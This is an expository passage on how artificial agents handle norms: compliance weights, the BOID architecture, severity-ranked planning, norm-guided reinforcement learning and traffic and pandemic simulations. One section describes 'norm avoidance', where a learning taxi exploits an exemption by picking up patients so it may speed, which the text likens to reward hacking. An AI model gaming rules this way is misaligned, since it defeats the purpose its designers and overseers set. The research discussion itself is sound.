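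The weights represent the agent's personality. The table shows two sets of weights applied to a rule that drivers must slow down in heavy rain, using invented scores and a threshold of 0.1.

| | Self-interest | Expected sanctions | Emotion | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for slowing down | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Weights of a balanced agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Weights of a selfish agent | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.14 |

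The balanced agent wants to slow down and the selfish one wants to keep its speed. The strength of either desire also depends on how relevant the rule is at the moment. Criado and colleagues use the case of a weather service that puts the chance of heavy rain at 75 per cent, which gives a relevance *r* of 0.75. With *w* for the size of the willingness, ignoring its sign, the strength of the desire is

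*rw* / (1 − *r* − *w* + 2*rw*).

This gives 0.43 for the balanced agent and 0.33 for the selfish one. The agent then weighs these desires against its other desires when it chooses a plan.

The model measures the benefit of compliance by the average strength of the desires it serves, so serving an additional, weaker desire lowers the measured benefit even though compliance has become more useful. If slowing down serves one desire of strength 0.9, the benefit is 0.9, but if it also serves a second desire of strength 0.1, the benefit falls to 0.5. The weights also stay the same for every norm, so a user who fears fines for parking but not for speeding would need different scores for the two.

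### Ranking motives instead of adding them

Many agent programs follow the belief-desire-intention model, in which beliefs describe the world, desires are states the agent would like to reach, and intentions are the goals or plans it has committed to. Several researchers have added norms to this model. In Kollingbaum's NoA, for example, the agent has no desires of its own. Obligations motivate it, and prohibitions limit its options. It breaks a norm mainly when norms conflict, and it never decides whether a norm is worth following.

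Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, gave obligations a place beside the agent's own motives. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each of these four components contains rules of the form "if this holds, add that", and the agent applies them in a fixed order:

1. The agent starts with what it observes.
2. It applies its belief rules until none of them adds anything.
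3. It turns to the next component in its order and applies one rule whose condition holds and whose conclusion does not contradict what it has already accepted.
4. It returns to its belief rules to work out the consequences, and then continues.
5. When no rule in any component applies, it passes the result to a planner, which selects actions.

A rule that comes early can block a later one, so the order of the components determines which motive the agent acts on when motives conflict. Of the 24 possible orders of the four components, Broersen and colleagues keep the six that begin with beliefs, because an agent that puts desires before beliefs engages in wishful thinking. They call an agent social if its obligations come before its desires and selfish if they come after. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) also classifies agents by how they resolve such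 conflicts.

In one of the BOID examples, an agent intends to go to a conference and would like to stay in a good hotel. It has an obligation not to spend too much, so it can have an expensive flight or an expensive hotel but not both. A secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The table compares two agents that differ only in the order of their last two components.

| | Order BIOD | Order BIDO |
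|---|---|---|
| Belief | The flight is expensive | The flight is expensive |
| Intention | Go to the conference | Go to the conference |
| Next motive | Obligation to limit spending | Desire for a good hotel |
| Result | Cheap hotel | Good hotel, and too much spent |

Both agents have the same beliefs, desires and obligations, and the designer can make the obedient one selfish by swapping two letters. The position of intentions also matters. If an agent of either type in the table already intends to go to the cinema when an obligation to visit its mother arises, it goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider.

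With a ranking, an agent does not have to put a number on guilt or estimate the chance of a fine, but neither can affect its decision. An agent that puts obligations first will give up something very valuable to obey a trivial rule. One that puts desires first will break the same rule whether the fine is €1 or €1,000, unless its designer gives it a separate desire to avoid fines. Criado Pacheco's main criticism is that the order is fixed in advance, so the agent cannot adjust it to circumstances the designer did not foresee. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) presented a successor to the architecture in *BOID*, to make explicit how an agent adopts goals and decides which should take priority.

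BOID has a further difficulty when laws conflict with social norms, because both belong to the obligations component. On the road where traffic moves at 70, the law requires the agent to drive at 50 and the social norm requires it to keep up. In the simplest version, every rule has its own rank, so the designer has already decided which obligation takes priority. Another version leaves such conflicts unresolved and produces several possible sets of conclusions, from which the agent must select one. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to select, including at random, but say all have drawbacks.

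### Four strategies for compliance

Agents can also differ in whose benefit they consider. Criado and colleagues built on work by Castelfranchi to propose four strategies for compliance, as Morris-Martin and colleagues report. The last column applies each strategy to the speed limit.

| Strategy | The agent complies | A driver with this strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Always | Keeps to 50 |
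| Instrumental | When compliance benefits the agent | Keeps to 50 if speeding would cost more than it gains |
| Cooperative | When compliance benefits the whole society | Keeps to 50 if this makes the road safer for everyone |
| Benevolent | When compliance benefits an agent it wants to favour | Keeps to 50 because a friend lives beside the road |

The expected-cost rule describes an instrumental agent. A cooperative agent would need to know how the norm affects others, which may depend on how many of them comply. For example, a speed limit of 50 may prevent accidents when everyone observes it, but one car driving at 50 among others at 70 may cause one. The unconditional strategy seems the simplest, but an agent cannot follow it when a law and a social norm require incompatible actions.

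López y López proposed strategies for deciding whether to obey a norm based on its sanctions and rewards. A fearful agent obeys every norm that carries a sanction, while one that responds to pressure obeys only if the sanction would harm it. A greedy agent follows norms that offer a reward, and a rebellious agent follows none. In a society that contains all of these types, a new fine too small to hurt anyone would change the behaviour of only the fearful agents.

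### Breaking a rule to serve its purpose

Morris-Martin and colleagues describe a proposal by Bench-Capon and Modgil that agents consider the values behind a norm, which a fine or a rank does not indicate, when deciding whether and how to break it. The designer records which values each action promotes or harms and gives the agent an ordering of these values. The agent then compares the arguments for and against each action, and an argument based on a higher value defeats one based on a lower value.

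A law that requires drivers to keep left serves the values of safety and progress. If a parked van blocks the left lane, a driver can wait behind it, cross into the right lane or drive along the pavement. Waiting is safe, but the driver makes no progress. Driving along the pavement endangers pedestrians. Crossing into the right lane allows progress and is safe if no car is coming the other way.

A driver who ranks safety above progress therefore obeys the law and waits while a car is approaching, but breaks it and crosses into the right lane when the road is clear. The same ordering rules out driving on the pavement, although that would also get the car past the van. A BOID agent that puts obligations first would stay behind the van unless its designer had added an exception for blocked lanes.

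Compliance can itself be one of the values an agent weighs. Bench-Capon observes that some people obey a law simply because it is the law, and suggests that a norm may work by adding this value to an agent's reasons. Its effect depends on how the agent ranks it against other values. If the driver ranks compliance above progress, it will wait behind the van until someone moves the van.

The method depends on what the designer knows and prefers, because somebody has to identify the relevant values, work out how each action affects them and choose the ordering. The effects often depend on what other agents do at the same time. For example, crossing into the right lane may be safe if an approaching driver is willing to stop. Bench-Capon and Modgil warn that imposing a particular ordering on all agents can produce a conformist society and limit the agents' autonomy.

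### Severity and duties that follow a violation

Sometimes an agent cannot comply with every norm and must choose which to violate. It could add up the fines for each option and choose the smallest total, but Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017), in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, object that many small violations can then count as worse than a very serious one. In security work, for example, revealing one document is always worse than revealing any number of less highly classified ones. If leaking a restricted document carries a penalty of 1 point and leaking a secret document carries 100, an agent that adds up points would leak one secret document rather than 101 restricted ones.

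Gasparini and colleagues instead rank norms by the severity of violating them. They point out that courts set sanctions after the event and in the light of the circumstances, so an agent may know in advance only that one violation is worse than another. Their example is a team that protects a harbour with a drone and a helicopter. The team has five obligations:

- The drone must always monitor the restricted area.
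- If the drone is not monitoring it, the helicopter must.
- If an unauthorised boat appears, somebody must intercept it.
- If nobody intercepts the boat, somebody must report it to headquarters.
- The drone must not reveal its location.

Suppose a boat appears. In one plan, the drone keeps monitoring the area and the team reports the boat without intercepting it, which violates one obligation. In another plan, the drone intercepts the boat while the helicopter monitors the area. This violates two, because the drone stops monitoring and reveals its location. If every violation carried the same fine, the first plan would be better. But Gasparini and colleagues rank failure to intercept as more serious than either violation in the second plan, so the second is better under their method.

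Their planner first reduces violations at the most serious level as far as it can. It then does the same at each lower level without increasing violations at the levels above. In tests, it found plans as good as those from existing methods, and took up to 50 per cent less time on the hardest problem. Because the order is strict, however, such a planner may accept many minor violations to make a serious one very slightly less likely.

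Two of the harbour rules take effect when another rule is broken. The helicopter must take over if the drone stops monitoring, and somebody must report a boat that nobody intercepts. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. A standard example, which Prakken and Sergot adapted from rules for holiday cottages, is that there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white.

| | There must be no fence | Any fence must be white |
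|---|---|---|
| No fence | Complies | Complies, because there is no fence to paint |
| White fence | Violates | Complies |
| Black fence | Violates | Violates |

Under the first rule alone, an owner who has already built a fence has no reason to prefer white to black. The second rule makes a white fence better than a black one, though having no fence is still best. Legal systems often contain rules like the second. For instance, a driver who causes an accident has to stop.

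Breaking a norm can create new duties, which an agent should consider before it breaks the norm. Broersen and colleagues discuss an example by Dignum and others in which Al has promised to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, but cannot do both. If Al does not intend to do Bob's task, he must tell Bob. This duty does not exist until Al decides to let Bob down, but it may affect his decision. Bob's task may be trivial, while failing to warn him would give Al a reputation for being unreliable. An agent that considers only the two conflicting promises would overlook this. The BOID architecture can therefore work out the full consequences of several choices before the agent selects one.

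### Norms for agents that learn from rewards

The designs above require a programmer to write down the agent's motives. A reinforcement-learning agent instead learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The simplest way to give it a norm is to subtract a penalty *k* from its reward for each violation. The agent then learns to maximise *R* − *kV*, where *R* is the reward for the task and *V* is the number of violations.

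Alcaraz (2026) notes in the dissertation *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (University of Luxembourg) that this kind of learning copes well with complex environments but does not guarantee what the agent has learned. The designer may not be able to tell whether the agent favours one norm over another or would violate a norm deliberately. Systems that reason with explicit rules are easier to inspect but struggle when the consequences of actions are uncertain.

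A normative supervisor combines the two approaches. The agent learns its task while a separate program reasons about the norms and signals any violations to the agent. In Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning, each situation has labels that describe it. The supervisor applies rules to these labels to determine whether a violation has occurred, and the agent learns to earn rewards while giving priority to compliance.

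Alcaraz's design, π-NoCCHIO, adds a debate about whether a norm applies. Advisors representing different stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, give reasons for and against applying it. One reason can suspend a norm, and a further reason can restore it. For example, an emergency might suspend a taxi's ban on speeding, but an icy road might restore it. Because the supervisor uses explicit arguments, a person can see why it decided that the norm applied.

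Supervision creates opportunities for evasion. Alcaraz describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent exploits the conditions under which a norm does not apply. For example, a taxi that is allowed to speed when carrying a patient might learn to pick up patients in order to speed. It would never commit a recorded violation, but it would defeat the norm's purpose. Alcaraz compares this to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and proposes methods to reduce it.

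Contrary-to-duty obligations are also difficult for these agents. A supervisor that reports only whether an action breaks the rules gives the same answer for a white fence and a black one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) acknowledges that norm-guided learning may fail in such cases and when norms conflict. It suggests graded penalties that depend on how much of the norm set the agent violates. The penalty might be 1 point for a white fence and 2 for a black one. The paper leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle these cases without further intervention by the supervisor.

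### Whether a penalty turns a prohibition into a price

Deducting points for a violation seems to deter an agent only when the penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the violation. Suppose that a taxi earns 8 points on a journey within the speed limit and 20 if it speeds, and that the penalty for speeding is 10. Speeding leaves it with 10 points rather than 8, so it learns to speed on every journey, even though the designer intended to forbid speeding.

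Agents can violate some norms and accept the sanction without doing harm. Bench-Capon gives the example of library fines. The library may prefer the income to having the book sit unborrowed, and the reader may be happy to pay to keep it longer. But no fine could compensate for a train crash, so the sanction for entering an occupied tunnel has to deter drivers from taking the risk at all.

A designer can try to deter violations by raising the penalty. In the taxi example, any penalty above 12 points makes speeding unprofitable. If the supervisor notices only one violation in four, the penalty has to exceed 48. But the designer may not know the largest gain the agent will ever find, and a very high penalty can stop the agent from working. Suppose even a careful journey carries a 2 per cent risk of an accidental violation. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the expected penalty is 20 points per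 journey, but the taxi earns only 8, so it learns to stay parked.

Another solution is to keep violations out of the sum. The agent learns separate estimates of each action's reward and the violations it will cause. It compares actions by violations first and uses reward only to break ties. Alcaraz's design uses a ranking of this kind, so no fare, however high, can justify speeding.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
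|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 | 1 |
| Drive within the limit | 8 | 0.02 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |

A strict ranking still keeps the taxi parked, because staying parked results in 0 violations and driving within the limit results in 0.02. The designer could treat differences of up to 0.05 violations as ties. The two options would then count as equally compliant, and the taxi would drive because driving earns more. Speeding would still be excluded. The agent may learn to use up this tolerance like a quota, but the tolerance does not grow with the reward.

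The objection therefore holds for agents that treat a penalty only as a subtraction from their reward, but not for every agent that faces a fine. In Villatoro and colleagues' model, a penalty also raises the norm's salience, so one agent can treat a deduction as a price while another treats the same deduction as evidence of a shared standard. People, too, sometimes treat a fine as a price. Under the expected-cost rule, a law is merely a price when *qS* and *c* are both zero, because then only the official penalty deters a violation.

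## Simulations that combine imposed rules with learned norms

When many agents decide for themselves whether to comply, their decisions form a practice that newcomers learn from. To study how such a practice develops alongside imposed rules, researchers need to include both in one simulated society. Darius and colleagues call this the hybrid approach, in which the designer starts the system with some norms and the agents develop others as they interact. Silk (2016) and Nest (2024) are two detailed examples. In Silk, cars at a crossroads cannot break the laws that prevent collisions, but they learn from experience who gives way. In Nest, agents in a pandemic enforce a ban on going out while ill, and the way they enforce it also affects how many of them get vaccinated, even though no rule requires vaccination.

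### Laws and recommendations at a crossroads

*Silk*, by Mashayekhi, Du and colleagues, proposes a society that agents continually enter and leave, like traders on the Silk Road. Mashayekhi's dissertation from the same year, *Regulation of Open Normative Multiagent Systems*, describes the design in full.

Two roads cross on a grid, and the four cells where they overlap form a shared zone. At each time step, or tick, a car moves one cell forward or stops, and it may turn at random in the zone. A collision occurs if two cars occupy the same cell of the zone. A conflict occurs if cars from crossing directions are about to enter the zone at the same time, which is unsafe even if they end up in different cells and don't collide.

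A central program called the generator watches the whole crossroads, while each car sees only five nearby cells. The procedure is as follows:

1. The generator predicts where the cars will be at the next tick.
2. If it foresees a collision that no existing law would prevent, it creates a law. The law describes the current positions of the cars and forbids going in that situation.
3. If it foresees a conflict that no existing norm covers, it creates a recommended norm and broadcasts it to the cars.
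4. Each car in a conflict either stops, which counts as accepting the recommendation, or goes, which counts as rejecting it.
5. Each car receives a payoff that depends on what the others did, and updates its estimate of how good its action was.
6. Cars pass their estimates on to newcomers travelling in the same direction.

In the experiment, the generator created one law, which holds a car back while another is crossing from the left in a particular cell. It also created three recommendations, one each for conflicts with a car on the left, on the right and on both sides. The law is regimented, but cars may ignore the recommendations without an official penalty.

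Every car in a conflict receives the same advice to stop. Some cars must ignore it for traffic to flow, but if every car did, they would all enter the zone together. The generator doesn't specify which cars should stop, so the cars have to learn this themselves.

### How the cars learn who gives way

The cars use a simple form of Q-learning. For each recommendation, a car keeps one utility for going and one for stopping. After each conflict, it moves the utility of the action it took a fifth of the way towards the payoff *r*:

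new utility = 0.8 × old utility + 0.2 × *r*.

All utilities start at zero. Suppose an eastbound car and a northbound car both go, and the eastbound car gets a payoff of −5. Its utility for going falls to −1. In the next conflict it stops while the northbound car goes, and earns 4. Its utility for stopping rises to 0.8, and the car now prefers to stop. If the same thing happens again, its utility for stopping rises to 1.44.

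Cars also sometimes pick an action at random. After *m* conflicts of the same kind among cars travelling in the same direction, a car does this with probability *e* raised to the power of −0.05*m*, which is about 50 per cent after 14 conflicts and 1 per cent after 92.

Mashayekhi tested two sets of payoffs. The table shows a car's payoff when it meets one car on its left and one on its right. If it meets only one other car, the first and last columns apply.

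| Society | Car | Action | Both others go | One goes, one stops | Both others stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | East–west | Go | −5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | East–west | Stop | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate | North–south | Go | −5 | −2 | 4 |
| Moderate | North–south | Stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Selfish | Any | Go | −5 | −2 | 4 |
| Selfish | Any | Stop | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The results are averages over 1,000 trials. By tick 12,500, the cars in the moderate society had settled on a convention in which north–south cars go and east–west cars stop. The payoffs favour this outcome. When one car from each road meets, both earn 4 if the north–south car goes first, but only 0.5 if the east–west car does. Both arrangements are stable because neither car gains by deviating alone. The cars found the better arrangement, but the designer had determined in advance which one that was.

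In the selfish society, the payoffs favour neither road. The north–south cars learned to go and the east–west cars to stop in 502 of the 1,000 runs, and the reverse happened in the other 498. The outcome depended on which direction's cars happened to try going more often at the start. Despite the name, a "selfish" car that stops for another earns 4, the same as the car that goes. The choice is therefore like choosing which side of the road to drive on, where either side works if everyone agrees. Silk produces a convention rather than a social norm in the strict sense, because no car penalises another for going out of turn.

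### Using law to correct an unfair convention

A convention that always lets the same road go first can be very unfair. If north–south traffic is heavy, east–west cars may wait for a long time. Learning alone cannot fix this, because a clash carries a penalty of 5 and no waiting car can do better by going.

The generator therefore also monitors delays. When some cars have waited five ticks, it imposes a law that stops the cars on the other road for one tick so that the waiting cars can cross. Then the convention applies again. The cars do not have to unlearn anything, but the generator has to repeat the correction whenever a new queue forms.

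Mashayekhi compared Silk with a fully actuated traffic signal, which detects waiting cars and gives them a green light. In the version with a correction for long waits, the signal could stay green for at most five ticks. The table gives the average travel time in ticks, and a car that never stopped would need 20.

| | Silk | Actuated signal | Silk's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a correction for long waits | 25.70 | 27.75 | 7.4% |
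| With a correction | 24.65 | 29.41 | 16.2% |

Silk was faster than the signal in both versions, and the correction doubled its advantage. Most of that change came from the signal, whose travel time rose by 1.66 ticks, while Silk's fell by 1.05. The signal could not turn green for the other road until the zone was empty, which may be why forced changes added so much travel time.

These figures also do not show how much the law or the recommendations contributed, because the same law against collisions applied to the signal and every version of Silk used recommendations. Mashayekhi did not test whether frequent corrections change what the cars learn. A car that the generator often holds back might come to rely on the generator, or might go more readily when it can.

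### The same problem without a central authority

Mashayekhi's dissertation introduced Cha, named after the tea ceremony, as a counterpart to Silk that has no generator. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) developed it further. Each car detects conflicts itself and creates a neutral rule that it "may" go in that situation. As the car gains experience, the rule becomes an obligation to go or a prohibition on going.

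The payoffs are also different. Two cars that both go lose 6 each. A car that goes while the other stops gains 5. A car that stops loses *d* raised to the power of 1.1, up to a maximum of 6, where *d* is the number of ticks it has waited. The loss is 1 after one tick, about 3.3 after three, and the same as in a collision after six. Cars on a busy road wait longer, so they have more reason to go.

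With equal traffic on both roads, the split was again close to even, at 508 runs to 492. When the north–south road had 30 per cent more traffic, the cars on the quieter road learned to stop, which keeps the average delay low. Mashayekhi and colleagues then reversed the traffic at tick 44,000. The convention had reversed too by about tick 50,000, although it had originally taken some 25,000 ticks to form. Silk cannot adapt this way because its payoffs are fixed.

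Without an imposed law, however, the cars in Cha have to collide before they learn to avoid collisions, and the number of collisions fell sharply only after about 20,000 ticks. In Silk, the generator predicts a collision and forbids the move before any car has made it. On a real road, preventing these early collisions would matter far more than a few ticks of travel time, and this is the strongest argument for the hybrid design.

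Cha also replaces the legal correction of unfair delays with a form of guilt. Cars share their waiting costs with one another. A car with right of way lowers its utility for going if the other car's cost exceeds its own by more than 4. The reduction is half of the amount above 4, so a difference of 6 lowers the utility by 1. After enough encounters, the car learns to give way to cars that have waited much longer. The penalty comes from within the agent, like the internal cost *c* in the expected-cost rule, and not from an authority.

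Mashayekhi and colleagues switched guilt on only after a convention had formed, because otherwise one might never have formed. Guilt had a modest effect, reducing the number of cars delayed by six ticks, the longest delay, from 650 to 425.

In a direct comparison, the average travel time was 19.98 ticks in Cha, 22.65 in Silk and 24.53 with the actuated signal, against a minimum of 19. The average in Cha was thus 11.79 per cent shorter than in Silk. The researchers ran Silk with Cha's payoffs but set the penalty for stopping to zero, because Silk cannot use payoffs that change. Only the cars in Cha were therefore penalised for waiting. This may explain part or all of the difference, so the result does not show that a central authority slows traffic down.

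Cha also has some imposed elements. The designer decides what counts as a conflict and how bad each outcome is. The cars must report their delays truthfully, since a car that exaggerated its wait would get priority it did not deserve.

### What an unbreakable law leaves out

The cars in Silk cannot break the law, so the simulation cannot show what happens when a law conflicts with a convention, as when the speed limit is 50 and traffic moves at 70. It also cannot show whether official penalties change how agents treat one another, because the authority never penalises anyone.

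Another problem with an unbreakable law is that nobody finds out if it is wrong. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses this problem by modelling an agent that must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. One version of the agent learns from experience how often each choice is right. Another has a built-in prohibition, which the paper treats as the limit of an ever stronger initial belief.

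Suppose an agent starts as if it had already seen ten cases, and breaking the rule was right in one of them, so it breaks the rule 10 per cent of the time. If breaking the rule turns out to be right in each of the next ten cases, the figure rises to 55 per cent. An agent that starts as if it had seen 1,000 cases, 100 of which favoured breaking the rule, moves only from 10 to 11 per cent after the same ten cases. An agent with a prohibition stays at zero whatever happens. This is useful when a single violation would be a disaster, but it is a drawback if the rule is mistaken. In Silk, if the generator wrongly predicted a collision, no car would ever enter the zone in that situation and discover that it was safe.

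*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later design. It gives a learning agent explicit legal and safety rules that it cannot break, as well as social norms that it can break. A neural network learns the social norms from records of human behaviour. If the agent chooses an action that the law forbids, the system carries out the closest permitted one instead. Choosing an action that violates either the rules or the norms also lowers the agent's reputation, a number between 0 and 1. A low reputation reduces the agent's rewards and increases its losses until the agent has complied for long enough to restore its reputation.

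How fast an agent's reputation recovers determines whether it respects a social norm. In one example, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 100 points, and walking on a lawn along the way violates a social norm. If its reputation recovers within four steps, cutting across the lawn is worth 86 points and walking round it 67, so the agent accepts the temporary loss of reputation and cuts across. If recovery takes nine steps, the best route over the lawn is worth 27, so the agent walks round.

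Varys and colleagues also tested a traffic junction. An agent with only the explicit rules drove legally but unsocially, while an agent trained only on data could not learn that safety rules mattered more than manners. HAVA combines explicit rules with learned norms, and always follows the law when the two conflict. But the simulation contains only one learning agent, and the social norms come from a fixed set of data, so no other agent can respond to a law by enforcing a norm more or less strictly.

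*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) studies the other part of Silk's design, the authority that corrects what agents have learned. The designers declare which outcomes are unacceptable, such as collusion or excessive inequality. A supervisor looks for persistent violations, traces them to the agents most responsible, and changes those agents' rewards or policies. Across 87,480 simulation runs, this lowered the share of violating interactions in 96 per cent of the configurations tested, by a median of 11.9 per cent. Total welfare hardly changed, but the effects on inequality were mixed. Alqithami also proved a weak guarantee, that the share of violations stays below 100 per cent if interventions cost more than an adversary can gain.

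Researchers have also begun to compare the two kinds of control among language-model agents. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, a test of their own technology, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found that unbreakable rules prevented offences in a simulated town, while sanctions did not change the offenders' later behaviour.

### A pandemic with one imposed rule

In Nest, agents can break the imposed rule, and other agents respond when they do. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulates 100 agents during a pandemic, 30 of them infected at the start. At each step an agent stays at home or visits a park, a café or a vaccination clinic. Its goal may be to rest, hike, shop or get vaccinated. It earns 1 point for achieving the goal, loses 1 for missing it and loses 2 if it dies. A healthy agent that meets an infected one usually catches the disease. Vaccination,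 which is 50 per cent effective, lowers this risk, and staying at home helps an infected agent recover.

The designers impose one rule, which bars agents with symptoms from the park, the café and the clinic. Tzeng and colleagues call it a social norm, but it is a legal norm in origin, since the designers state it and the agents have it from the beginning. Its enforcement is social, because healthy agents react to those who break it. They can do so in four ways:

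- A sanction forces the offender to quarantine at home for several steps and costs it 1 point.
- An expressed emotion, such as open disapproval, has an immediate cost with half the weight of a sanction.
- A direct message warns the offender that it may face a sanction. The offender treats this as a possible future penalty, also at half weight.
- A hint, such as coldness towards the offender, leaves it to infer what it did wrong. It has the immediate cost of an expressed emotion and also counts as a possible future penalty, at 30 per cent of the weight of a sanction.

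Agents in the same place see these reactions and learn from them too. The agents use Q-learning, and the researchers trained them for 100,000 steps before measuring the results.

Tzeng and colleagues compared five societies. In the first, agents do not react to one another. In the second, they use only sanctions, and in the other three they combine sanctions with one of the softer reactions. The total rate of reactions is the same in the four societies that have them. The table gives percentages, averaged over 20 runs of 2,000 steps.

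| | No reactions | Sanctions alone | With emotions | With messages | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of sanctions | 0 | 38 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rate of softer reactions | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Infected agents at home | 61 | 96 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| Healthy | 46.3 | 77.6 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 97.5 |
| Infected | 13.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Dead | 41.0 | 19.8 | 29.1 | 20.8 | 2.1 |
| Vaccinated | 82.4 | 36.7 | 32.7 | 35.3 | 93.6 |

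Peer enforcement strengthened the imposed rule. Without it, 61 per cent of infected agents stayed at home, and with any form of it at least 95 per cent did. Hints added only three or four percentage points to this. Tzeng and colleagues count staying at home as an emergent norm because more than 90 per cent of infected agents followed it. But an agent has only four places to go, and the rule bars anyone with symptoms from three of them, so staying at home is how those agents comply with the rule.

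The differences in health are much larger. In the society with hints, 97.5 per cent of agents were healthy at the end and 2.1 per cent had died, compared with 77.6 and 19.8 per cent under sanctions alone. Gentler enforcement was not always better, since replacing some sanctions with expressed emotions led to more deaths. Hints may have worked best because each one had a stronger effect on the agent that received it. An emotion had only an immediate effect and a message served only as a forecast, but a hint did both. The researchers equalised how often agents reacted, but not how strong the effect of each reaction was.

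All communication in Nest is also honest, and agents can interpret one another's reactions, although they mistake one healthy agent in five for a sick one. A dishonest agent could accuse a healthy rival to get it quarantined, or warn others away from a café it wanted to itself. Hints might be especially easy to abuse because they give no reason that anyone could check.

### Vaccination, which no rule required

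The vaccination rates are the most puzzling result. When agents did not react to one another, 82 per cent got vaccinated. With sanctions alone the rate was 37 per cent, and with hints it was 94 per cent. Punishing agents for going out while ill seems to have made them less willing to get vaccinated.

One explanation is that isolation substitutes for vaccination. An agent can avoid the disease by getting vaccinated, but it also benefits when infected agents stay at home. Infections averaged 48 without any reactions and 14 under sanctions alone, and a vaccine is worth more to an agent with an even chance of infection than to one with a one-in-seven chance. Tzeng and colleagues hint at this explanation when they observe that agents in the societies with low vaccination rates learned to value isolation instead.

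Substitution alone cannot explain these results. If isolation simply made vaccination less necessary, the society with hints, which had the most isolation, should have had the lowest vaccination rate, but it had the highest. Some other effect of hints would have to outweigh the substitution, and the experiment does not identify it.

Another explanation is that the ban also covers the clinic, so an agent that looks ill may be sanctioned for going there to get vaccinated. Healthy agents run this risk too, because others see them as mildly ill 10 per cent of the time and as critically ill another 10 per cent of the time. Healthy agents sanction mild cases 50 per cent of the time and critical ones 80 per cent of the time. If these rates apply to how ill an agent looks, a healthy agent that meets another healthy agent at the clinic has a 13 per cent chance of being quarantined. An infected agent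 without symptoms looks mildly ill half the time, so its chance is 25 per cent.

This explanation is also incomplete. Vaccination was no higher in the societies with emotions or messages than in those with sanctions alone, even though sanctions were only about half as frequent. The softer reactions may have deterred visits to the clinic too, but then it is unclear why hints did not.

Deaths complicate the comparison further. Without reactions, 41 per cent of agents died, compared with 20 per cent with sanctions alone. Vaccinated agents are more likely to survive, so a rate calculated among survivors would overstate how many agents had chosen vaccination. Tzeng and colleagues define the measure only as the percentage of agents who are vaccinated, so it is unclear whether it includes agents who died.

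The design cannot establish that the drop from 82 to 37 per cent was crowding out, because the society without reactions had no vaccination norm to weaken. Its agents got vaccinated because the designers had given them vaccination as a goal and rewarded them for achieving it. No agent expected others to get vaccinated or penalised those who refused. The 82 per cent rate was also below the researchers' own threshold of 90 per cent for a norm.

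The experiment varied how agents enforced the ban, but the ban was part of the environment in all five societies, so there was no society without it for comparison. The researchers also did not test whether vaccination would recover if the sanctions were removed after agents had learned to live with them.

A few changes to the simulation would distinguish between the explanations. If the ban no longer covered the clinic and vaccination rose under sanctions alone, fear of sanctions at the clinic would be the likely explanation. If vaccination stayed low, the researchers could hold the risk of infection constant to test for substitution. To test for crowding out, they would need to start with a society in which agents already urged one another to get vaccinated and penalised those who refused. They could then add the ban and its sanctions, and measure whether agents stopped urging and penalising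 one another.

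## How a public authority can strengthen enforcement by peers

An authority can strengthen peer enforcement without punishing anyone by publicly declaring which acts are wrong. Stopping an offender often takes several peers at once, and they cannot act together if they disagree about what counts as an offence. This is the main argument for crowding in. In the expected-cost rule, the official penalty *pF* stays at zero, but the authority's declaration raises *q*, the probability that peers react. In Nest, the pandemic simulation, the authority and peers divide the work in a similar way.

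Peer enforcement can break down without an authority. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) examines a 1986 model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in which individuals punish defectors. The paper reports that norms could collapse when the model ran for long enough, and suggests that such a collapse can motivate a society to set up a central authority that enforces laws. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) considers a weaker authority that only classifies acts and leaves all punishment to peers.

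### A seller, two customers and a public rulebook

Hadfield and Weingast wanted to explain how law could work where no government enforces it, as in medieval Iceland or among merchant guilds. In their model, one seller deals with two customers, A and B, in every period. It has six main premises:

1. The seller sometimes has a chance to save money by delivering less than it promised. Both customers can observe every delivery.
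2. A customer's only way to punish the seller is to boycott it for a period. A boycott by one customer costs the seller less than it gains by cheating, but a boycott by both costs it more.
3. A boycott also hurts the customer, because buying is worthwhile even from a seller that cheats now and then.
4. Each customer judges deliveries by a private standard that nobody else can predict. For example, a delay of two days may ruin one business and make no difference to another.
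5. The customers cannot agree on a boycott in advance, so each decides alone.
6. An outside institution, such as a court, a guild or a village's elders, supplies public rules that classify every delivery as wrongful or not. It has no power to punish.

Suppose the seller charges 11 and an honest delivery costs it 6, so it earns 5 from an honest sale and saves 6 by cheating. It values money in the next period at 80 per cent of money now, so each customer who leaves for one period costs it 4. It can cheat only one customer at a time.

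| Customers who boycott | Gain from cheating | Loss from boycotts | Net result for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| One | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Both | 6 | 8 | −2 |

A joint boycott can deter the seller even if it is not certain to happen. If each customer joins with probability *x*, the seller expects to lose 8*x*, so it stops cheating once *x* exceeds 75 per cent.

Private standards alone cannot produce that level of certainty. If A boycotts the seller over a delay, B does not know whether A has been wronged, and the seller does not know which future delays will anger A. Public rules give all three a shared standard, so B can tell when to join the boycott and the seller can tell which delays to avoid.

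### When customers will join

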